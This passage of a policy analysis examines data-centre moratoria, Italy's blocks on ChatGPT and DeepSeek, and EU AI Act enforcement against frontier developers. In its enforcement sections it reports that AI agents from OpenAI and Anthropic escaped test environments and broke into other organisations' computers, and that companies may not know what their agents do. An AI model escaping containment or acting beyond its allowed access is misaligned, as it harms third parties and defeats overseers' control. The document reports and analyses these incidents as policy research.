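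This helps explain why forecasts of the damage vary so much. In August the research firm BloombergNEF thought the pause put 20 per cent of planned American capacity at risk of delay, as Walton (2026) reported in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*. Rystad Energy's November forecast, in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), is much milder. Rystad expects developers to add 121 GW across the United States between 2027 and 2030, with about 3 GW of that delayed if Hinojosa's moratorium lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. Only 16 per cent of the capacity that Rystad expects still needs approval, and about half of what developers plan for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. Rystad's figure seems the better guide to real computing power, because it leaves out most of the speculative projects.

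### Moratoria proposed because of AI risk

The clearest attempt to reduce AI risk by restricting data centres is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States until Congress passes a broad AI law that includes federal review of AI products before release. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* reports that Sanders's reasons included electricity prices, jobs and "our very survival as human beings on this planet". The bill has not become law. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) proposes a further "Limits to AI Act", also partly to protect humanity from AI.

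Critics argued that the bill would push AI development abroad. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said it might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act", according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). The sponsors had partly anticipated this objection. Their bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar protections, so American developers could not simply ship their chips to Malaysia.

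But Chinese developers could keep building with Chinese chips, so the critics have a point in the long run. Their argument is weaker in the short run, because the bill would leave existing American data centres running. Of the computing power added since 2022, the United States has about seven times as much as China, according to Epoch AI. Even if China matched the recent worldwide growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would need about 20 months to catch up with a frozen American total, and its limited chip supply would probably make it take longer. Leaving existing data centres running also weakens the bill as a safety measure, because American developers could go on training frontier models in them. Turner Lee and West object to moratoria more broadly in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, arguing that companies would still need someone to hold them accountable.

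### What carbon prices suggest about relocation

Climate economists have much more data on relocation than anyone studying AI does. They define the leakage rate as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall in emissions at home, a ratio of the same kind as r. They typically predict it by simulating the world economy with and without a carbon price in one region. The carbon price makes that region's steel more expensive, so some buyers switch to foreign steel. It also reduces the region's demand for coal and oil, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more.

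*Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (Caron, 2022) reviews both models and studies of past prices, and finds average leakage of 10 to 30 per cent across whole economies. Leakage can be much higher for a small country acting alone. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimates about 70 per cent for a national carbon tax in Denmark. Part of this may come from the EU's shared cap on emissions, because another European company can use a permit that a Danish one no longer needs. Similarly, other buyers may take the AI chips that a region turns away.

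Studies of past carbon prices give less consistent results than the models. The review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* reports evidence that companies moved investment abroad under the EU scheme and Chinese pilot schemes, and that electricity trade shifted emissions between American states. The evidence on trade in goods is mixed, perhaps partly because heavy industry is hard to move. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, cites a model in which 29 per cent of cement production leaks abroad. It also cites a review that predicts little leakage in practice because transport costs and local market conditions favour local producers.

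Those obstacles barely apply to training an AI model. The product is a file, which costs almost nothing to send, and nobody using the model can tell where it was trained. A large cloud company has data centres in many countries and can move a training run between them without building anything. Data centres that answer users' questions have more reason to stay near them, because distance adds delay, and this may be part of Johor's appeal. New data centres of either kind still need land and a power connection, which can take years to arrange.

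Unlike a carbon price, a ban also gives a company no option to pay and stay where it is. A ban on new sites affects only new investment, which is where studies of past carbon prices have found relocation. For a small region that limits training on its own, 70 per cent therefore seems a reasonable lower guess for r, and 90 per cent or more is plausible. These are judgements, as nobody has measured r for AI training. With these values, the estimated delay from a one-year EU halt is still a few days.

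### Limits in many places at once

A project can relocate only if another place will take it, and more places are refusing. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, and lawmakers in 14 other states considered bills to ban or delay them, according to S&P Global. Climate policy gives some support to the idea that such limits become more effective as more places adopt them, because models predict less leakage when carbon prices cover more of the world's emissions.

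Whether this works for AI depends on whether chips or powered sites are scarcer. In the simplest model, the world's computing power grows each year by the number of new chips or the number that powered sites can hold, whichever is smaller. While chips are scarcer, closing a site just sends its chips elsewhere, and r stays near 1. Once sites are scarcer, each further closure leaves chips unused, and r falls towards zero. Many moratoria might therefore have almost no effect until enough sites have closed to make sites the scarcer input.

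The evidence is mixed on whether data centres or chips are scarcer. Power grids across the United States have about 70 GW to spare in their most strained hours, against about 85 GW of requests from new data centres by 2030, according to S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand*. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could face delays, for reasons including power, equipment and local opposition. The Europe 2031 forecasters, however, think chip production is the limit. Brandt Vermillion, an energy analyst quoted in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, thinks a shortage of chips is the bigger worry for Texas if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits.

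Rystad's longer scenario shows roughly how much the American pauses might delay construction at most. If they last another year, the country would have about 170 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. The difference is about three and a half months of construction at the pace Rystad expects for 2029 and 2030, and most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030. Frontier AI would probably be delayed by less, because these totals cover all data centres and developers short of space could put their most important training runs first.

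Rystad expects stricter financial terms to outlast the pauses. Virginia, for instance, will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt. A one-gigawatt site could need $1.5 billion in collateral, which would deter speculators much more than the companies that build frontier models.

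## Italy: blocking ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Limits on data centres don't stop people from using models trained elsewhere. Italy has twice restricted the use of AI models rather than their development. Its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italian users' data in March 2023 and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek a similar order in January 2025. Both orders were based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and did not concern catastrophic risk. But a government trying to keep a dangerous model from its people would face the same practical problems.

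### ChatGPT in 2023

On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), by the Italian news agency AGI. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting such data in bulk to train models. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what its users type, so in practice the order required OpenAI to close the service in Italy. OpenAI shut out users there and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so the Garante did not have to block any internet traffic.

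Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, set out the authority's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, ask users in Italy to declare that they were adults, and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to let people correct or delete false statements about themselves. It had until the end of September to introduce a proper age check to keep out children under 13.

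ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a new form that let EU citizens keep their data out of training, so the Italian order also helped people in other countries. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with the changes OpenAI made and says OpenAI probably would not have made them voluntarily. However, the changes all concerned privacy and children, and OpenAI did not have to change what the model could do or test it for dangerous abilities.

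In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that the company had never run the public information campaign it had been told to run. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base, and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024. The judge held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland then. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules.

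The judgment also makes it harder for Italy to repeat its 2023 block. The GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, but Italy probably could not maintain a longer block on OpenAI by itself.

### DeepSeek in 2025

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what they did with users' data. They replied the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, this time with no end date. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) objected that the companies stored data in China, offered a privacy policy only in English and had no representative in the EU.

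The block was partial from the start. On the day of the order, the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. People who had already downloaded the app could keep using it, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*.

It is less clear how complete the block became later. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which had its own case against DeepSeek in 2025, describes the chat page as accessible from Italy since November 2023, which suggests that the privacy order had not blocked it. But the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote in March 2026 that the ban was continuing and had "effectively excluded" DeepSeek from the Italian market. Both could be true if the app has stayed out of the app stores while the website is still accessible.

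OpenAI obeyed quickly because it wanted to keep selling in Europe. DeepSeek had no office outside China and claimed to have no plans for Italy, so the Garante had little to threaten it with. Since the Rome judgment, the Garante has been freest to act against companies with no base in the EU, which also have the least reason to obey. The EU AI Act's power to remove a model from the whole European market would at least let regulators threaten a bigger loss.

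### How Italians got round the ChatGPT block

A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through another country, which hides the user's location from websites. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) looks for signs that people were evading Italy's ban in Google searches about VPNs and in the use of Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations. It uses figures from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban.

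On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above this estimate, and over the week they averaged 21 points above it. Google's scale sets peak interest at 100, so these points are not percentages of all searches. The number of people using Tor in the ordinary way barely changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by about 9 per cent.

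The surge in searches faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this is consistent with people regaining access, though some may have given up. They had no daily figures on VPN use, so they could not measure what share of Italy's ChatGPT users evaded the block.

The same economists checked whether the ban changed how much programmers produced. They compared the activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They then subtracted the change among users in Austria, France and Spain from the change in Italy, to remove anything that affected all four countries alike. On an average day, about 23 per cent of users recorded some productive activity. The economists estimated that the ban raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

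An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more dramatic result, a fall in output of around 50 per cent in the first two working days. That figure came from a sample of about 8,000 users and covered only software releases by those who listed an employer or other organisation. The daily chance of such a release fell by about 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4 per cent. Total activity in the same group showed no clear change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 per cent figure should no longer be used.

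*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period and did find a loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, and estimated that the ban cut Italian programmers' output by 6.4 per cent, or by 8.7 per cent in its first week. The results may differ partly because Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything that day. But the studies also disagree about beginners, who produced more without ChatGPT in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study and lost the most output in *Beyond Code*.

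If output did fall, the block must have affected many people despite the VPNs. The estimated loss was smaller over the whole month (6.4 per cent rather than 8.7), perhaps because people gradually found ways round the block, but the difference could be noise. Neither team measured harm, so there is no evidence on whether Italians were safer that April. The studies are also a poor guide to how much a block would reduce output now, because ChatGPT was only four months old and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available.

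### Models that anyone can download

D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users'* mentions that DeepSeek is also an open-weight model. The Garante's order covers the companies' own service but not copies of the model on Italian computers, which nobody can recall. Privacy law would also be a weak ground for banning those copies, since a firm that runs DeepSeek on its own server sends no data to China. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run, but anyone can rent a machine with those chips by the hour, in Italy or elsewhere.

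A block can keep a closed model's abilities from most local users only until an open-weight model reaches the same level. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The longest that a new block could keep a capability out of reach is therefore roughly

lag − time since the closed model's release

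A block that began on release day would last four to seven months in this sense. The Garante acted against ChatGPT four months after its launch. With today's lag, a block that late would last at most three months, and possibly no time at all.

A standing block on all closed models does better, because the delay applies again to each new model. Local users would stay four to seven months behind the frontier for as long as open-weight models did. That lag could grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or shrink if they caught up. It is also an average over many tasks, so open-weight models might match closed ones on a particular dangerous skill much sooner or much later.

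Once open-weight models have caught up, blocking closed ones might even make misuse a little more likely. OpenAI can refuse a request or close the account of someone who keeps asking for help with malware. A person running an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, and no company sees the requests.

### The risks a block can lower

A block can reduce harm from domestic use, the U in the earlier formula. It can protect people from the product itself, such as a leak of their conversations or bad advice to a child. It can also stop casual misuse by residents, for example by someone who would ask a chatbot to write a scam email but wouldn't bother to install a VPN.

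The earlier invented numbers put U at 8 units and harm from abroad (X) at 90. Suppose that the blocked product causes half of U, that the block keeps out 80 per cent of its users, and that half of the people it keeps out switch to another model that is just as risky. The reduction is then

8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 units out of 100

Even a perfect block on every AI product could remove no more than 8 units.

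The estimate of 1.6 assumes that the people who evade the block are no more dangerous than the people it stops, which is probably too optimistic. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. A block therefore restricts law-abiding companies quite effectively, while someone planning a serious cyberattack has a strong reason to spend ten minutes getting round it.

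X barely changes, because criminals abroad keep their access to the model and foreign developers can still lose control of their next systems. The block costs those developers some revenue, but Italy is too small a market for that to slow them noticeably. Blocking a foreign chatbot also does not prevent frontier development at home. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China among the countries with no access to ChatGPT, and China is now a host state.

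### Products that companies withhold from Europe

Some companies have kept AI products out of Europe without being ordered to. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Apple was in dispute with the European Commission over the same law, so it had an interest in showing Europeans what they could lose through regulation. A foreign government can also cut users off, as an American export order did in June 2026.

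Meta did something similar with Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models released in September 2024. Under its terms of use, people living in the EU and companies based there may not use the versions that can interpret images, although they may use products that others build with them. A European company with a legal department will probably comply, but an anonymous user can download a copy from someone else, so the terms have little effect on deliberate misuse.

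European regulators have also persuaded companies to hold off using European data. After pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. When Meta resumed, it had added clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical protections for the data. Meta released Llama 3.2 during the pause, so it evidently did not need the European posts to keep building new models.

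## The EU AI Act: rules for models built abroad

Most developers want to sell in Europe, although Apple and Meta have held some products back. The EU AI Act of 2024 relies on this by setting duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they trained them. In the earlier example, this kind of market rule removed about twelve times as much exposure when developers complied worldwide as when they complied only locally. How much the Act protects Europeans therefore depends mostly on whether it changes what developers do outside the EU.

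### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

The Act applies to a company, wherever it is based, once it places a model on the EU market. This means making the model available there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. Offering a model through a chatbot counts, and so does releasing an open-weight model that Europeans can download. A developer based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU before release, so that the regulator has someone to deal with.

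Article 53 sets the duties for every GPAI model, most of which are paperwork. The provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not pose that risk. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The risks include biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI acting outside human control,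 according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But some strong models, such as DeepSeek-R1, appear to fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually if it notices the model and can justify the decision.

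The Act leaves open how a company should test a model or decide that a risk is acceptable. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter write a framework explaining how they will judge and limit risks, and then a report on each new model. They send both documents to the Commission's AI Office through a secure platform.

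OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first published list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but they must show in another way that they meet them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Informal talks with companies remain its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks are not enough, it can demand information (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), order the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market (Article 93), and impose fines. A further regulation took effect on 10 August. It covers, among other things, how companies must give evaluators access to a model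 and how they can respond before being fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

This was a significant change because access to models had depended on developers' goodwill. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI approached the Commission about giving it access to a model, while talks with Anthropic were more difficult, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extra time matters less each month because frontier developers replace their models so often.

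### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine for a GPAI provider is €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the ceiling is

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

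There seems to be no reliable public figure for what a frontier developer earns in the EU. As an illustration, a company that made 15 per cent of its sales there would take in $3 billion a year, five times the maximum fine of $600 million. Leaving the EU to avoid a single fine would be foolish. But revenue overstates what the market is worth, because answering users' questions takes expensive chips. If the company kept only a fifth of its European revenue after such costs, it would earn $600 million a year there, and would have no financial reason to stay if it expected to pay the maximum fine every year.

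An order to withdraw a model is a bigger threat than a fine, because the company would lose its European income for as long as the order lasted. An order would also hurt European customers, who might have to use worse tools than their American competitors. The Commission would probably use this power only in an extreme case.

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a safety test lets the same company release a product a month early, and that the product brings in a tenth of the company's turnover. The extra month is worth about $167 million. If the company sees a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, its expected penalty is $120 million, so skipping the test is still profitable. If it sees a one-in-two chance, the expected penalty is $300 million, which is more than it would gain. The maximum fine looks high enough to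 influence a frontier developer, but only if the developer believes that the Commission is likely to catch it and willing to punish it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. A Mondaq article gives the date as 29 August, but that must be wrong, since Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

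The Mondaq article describes two sets of questions from the AI Office. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data or joined informal talks. The figure of 30 companies may therefore mainly reflect copyright enforcement, although press reports often link it to AI safety.

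OpenAI and Anthropic received closer attention because some of their AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers over the summer. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. According to a press report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, they also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control and whether people can still monitor new models.

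The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a duty to report incidents will miss some even when companies are honest.

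On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had taken no formal decision against either company by then. It does not seem to have fined any other GPAI provider under the Act.

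The AI Office has a small staff for this work. It employs more than 140 people, including just over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit has a technical background. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising GPAI models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Other EU bodies can help. The EU's cybersecurity agency has access to American frontier models, and both it and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The research centre runs the Chinese models on its own machines, so it does not need the developers' cooperation.

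More staff would not fully solve the problem, because much of what the AI Office checks comes from the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices so that outsiders could compare companies' decisions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories of a November open letter to EU leaders made a similar complaint about companies' declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' computing use and test results itself.

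### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Even perfect enforcement in Europe would do little about harm from abroad (X) unless companies also changed what they do elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) describe two decisions that determine whether they would. A company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it then chooses between selling the compliant product everywhere and keeping a separate version for Europe. The de facto Brussels effect happens only if the company stays and sells the compliant version everywhere.

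They list five conditions that make this more likely: a large market with a few multinational sellers, rules stricter than those elsewhere, a capable regulator, customers and suppliers who don't leave when the rules raise costs, and a high cost of making two versions. Their report came out when the AI Act was still a proposal without duties for GPAI models. They thought there might be a Brussels effect for such models if complying required developers to change them fundamentally.

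Frontier AI fits the market condition well, since a handful of companies sell much the same models worldwide and Europe has many users. The condition about customers also seems to hold for now, because Europeans who want the best models have to buy them from abroad. It may not hold for less demanding work. According to LB.ua, a leading German technology company said in October 2026 that it was replacing Mistral's models with Chinese open-weight ones, so at least some European buyers will switch suppliers for a model they like better.

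The Act is clearly stricter than the laws of the other middle powers. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Their sample leaves out the United States, though, where California has passed its own law for frontier developers. Where that law already requires the same thing as the AI Act, a change in California cannot be attributed to the Act.

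A capable regulator is currently the weakest of the five conditions. Siegmann and Anderljung meant a regulator that can both write good rules and punish those who break them. Even critics give the Code some credit for how its rules are written, but a safety unit of about 40 people that has yet to fine anyone has shown little ability to punish violations.

They also predicted that other legislatures would copy parts of the Act, the de jure form of the effect. They thought this was unlikely for the US federal government, plausible for American states and more likely for China, which has often borrowed from European law. California's 2025 law fits the prediction, but governments worried about the same models could also write similar laws independently.

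### Whether companies can comply only in Europe

Researchers disagree most about the cost of making two versions. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI companies can split compliance by market much more easily than they could with the GDPR. To obey the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Running both tiers costs little because the model, which is the expensive part, is already finished.

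Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the duty to reduce risks might eventually force changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specified its requirements early enough for developers to build them in. Iradukunda (2025) goes further and argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to the products built on it. Adapting a model for each market would be costly, so signatories would follow the Code worldwide.

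Both arguments seem right about different duties. The table is a rough attempt to separate them.

| Duty | Could a company limit it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the AI Office | Yes, cheaply | None |
| Public summary of training data | No, anyone can read it | More information about the same model |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | No, since the model is the same everywhere | Depends on how the company responds to the results |
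| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only with a second version of the model | Same protection as in Europe |
| Filters and monitoring of accounts | Yes, by the customer's location | Possibly none |
| Protecting the model from theft | Not usefully, since a thief needs only one copy | Same protection as in Europe |

The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for security and safety training, which are also the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk. The main worry is filters, the separate programs developers often use to block dangerous requests before they reach the model or to check its answers. Developers could switch these off for customers outside Europe without changing the model. They have some reason not to, since a company whose American customers built a weapon with its model would be in serious trouble at home. But that incentive comes from American law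 and the company's own reputation rather than from the EU's rules.

The Act's influence is very hard to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code asks for something similar. If one of them now tests whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, it may have done so without the Act. The Commission says its talks with developers were meant to improve their practices, but the talks are confidential. There seems to be no public example of a developer changing a frontier model, or a safety practice outside Europe, because of the Act.

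The best-documented effect so far is on what the Commission knows. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it on their incidents before the public heard about them, and they are now answering questions about what they changed afterwards. The Act probably contributed to this, since the incidents became public in July, just before the Commission gained its new powers. A regulator that knows more may be able to warn European companies earlier or spot a pattern across developers. That would reduce exposure somewhat even if no model changed.

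### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use starts long before a model goes on sale. Engineers test the model, write code with it and use it to help train the next generation. It may be more dangerous at this stage than anything on the market, because it is newer and may not yet have its full safeguards.

The Act deals with this stage poorly. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Under the Act's preamble, the duties for general-purpose AI models also do not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to speed up its own research could probably rely on this, although someone could argue that the research is essential to its products.

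The Code partly closes the gap for models that reach Europe. Signatories agree that they should assess and reduce risks, and protect the model from theft, throughout its life, including development before release. The duty to notify also gives the Commission some early warning. But the Code is a way of meeting the Act's duties, so it is unlikely to bind a company more widely than the Act does. If a developer never offers a model in the EU, the Act gives the Commission no clear right to ask about it.

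It is now disputed whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the research exemption excludes them. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply to testing, but said that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

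The Commission's position is easiest to defend if the agents ran on models that Europeans could already buy. The developer would then have had duties for those models, and a serious incident during a new test would be evidence about a product on the market. If the models were unreleased, the Commission would have to argue that an escape counts as placing them on the market, which is a strained reading of a phrase about commercial supply. This is one reason its November question about which models were involved matters.

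Even if the Commission wins, the rule would apply only after an escape. The threat of a fine might make developers more careful beforehand, but nobody from the AI Office would have checked the test environment. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would help with this problem, though American companies would presumably have to agree to let them in. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and employees may be its best source on models that their companies have not announced.

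The gap reduces what the Act can achieve even if everything else goes well. In the earlier example, with U at 8 units and X at 90, suppose that a third of X comes from models that companies use only internally or never offer in Europe. A rule that makes all other models 5 per cent safer worldwide then removes

0.05 × (8 + 60) = 3.4 units

instead of the original 4.9. The share could easily be higher if developers keep their most capable models to themselves for longer. The Act may even encourage this slightly, since a company can avoid its duties for a while by using a model internally or releasing it in Europe last.

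### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay from early 2026, that middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier development. He agrees with Iradukunda that developing a separate product for Europe is infeasible, so setting conditions on access to a vital market amounts to regulating development. But he objects that the United States will not allow such regulation.

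Leicht expects developers to accept the Code while compliance is easy. Once a requirement becomes burdensome, he predicts, they will ask the American government for help, and the EU will back down because it fears retaliation. He thinks the GDPR succeeded partly because officials negotiated it before most politicians were paying attention, and companies had adapted by the time the opposition grew. AI, however, is getting political attention from the start. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. Leicht doubts that a Democratic president would welcome European control of American companies either.

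Events since then give his critics some support. Leicht pointed to the repeated delays in enforcing the Act, but the latest delay concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and did not affect the powers over GPAI models. Those powers took effect on schedule, and the Commission used them within a month. Leicht had also conceded that the Act's general weaknesses apply least to this part, and had called the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool. The summer's incidents gave the Commission a better reason to act than it had when he wrote. Virkkunen says that several American states are investigating too, which would make it harder to present a European inquiry as an attack on American industry.

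But this does not refute his main prediction. Answering questions takes some of a developer's lawyers' time, and he never said the EU would be unable to ask them. His prediction will be tested if the Commission fines an American frontier developer or orders it to change a model, and the company refuses to comply. Until then, mild enforcement that Washington tolerates is consistent with both sides' views. Companies and the Commission also already know about the risk of retaliation, so the Commission may be asking for less in ways that outsiders cannot see.

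Leicht also argues that regulation from outside backfires. American opponents of AI safety rules can call them "European-style", and governments in middle powers may stop listening to advocates who seem to put global goals ahead of the national interest. This is plausible, but he offers little evidence of how much it matters. Any damage to the cause of AI safety in the United States has not stopped voters and state legislators there from becoming more worried about AI since he wrote.

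He would rather see middle powers prepare for models they cannot control, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The earlier list of rules left this out because it does not restrict AI, but it can reduce exposure just as well. If better defences prevented 5 per cent of the harm from abroad in the example, they would remove 4.5 units, almost as much as the worldwide market rule does before allowing for internal use. They would also work against misuse of open-weight models, and would not need the cooperation of any foreign company or government. They would probably help less against a highly capable system that nobody controls, or against a country that dominates others through its lead in AI. For those risks, changing how developers build and test models would help much more, if Europe could bring that about.

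Europe could work on both the Code and defence, which need some of the same experts. Leicht replies that talent, money and political goodwill are limited, so work on the Code takes effort away from defence. That is a fair point about the small organisations he is addressing, but it is weaker for the EU as a whole, where a safety unit of 40 people is a tiny expense.

### Whether the Act favours Chinese developers

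Another objection is that the Act slows American companies more than Chinese ones. American developers have signed the Code, have offices in Europe and earn money there. A Chinese developer that publishes an open-weight model may have none of these ties. If the Act delayed only American models, Chinese developers would catch up a little, and they might be less careful about safety.

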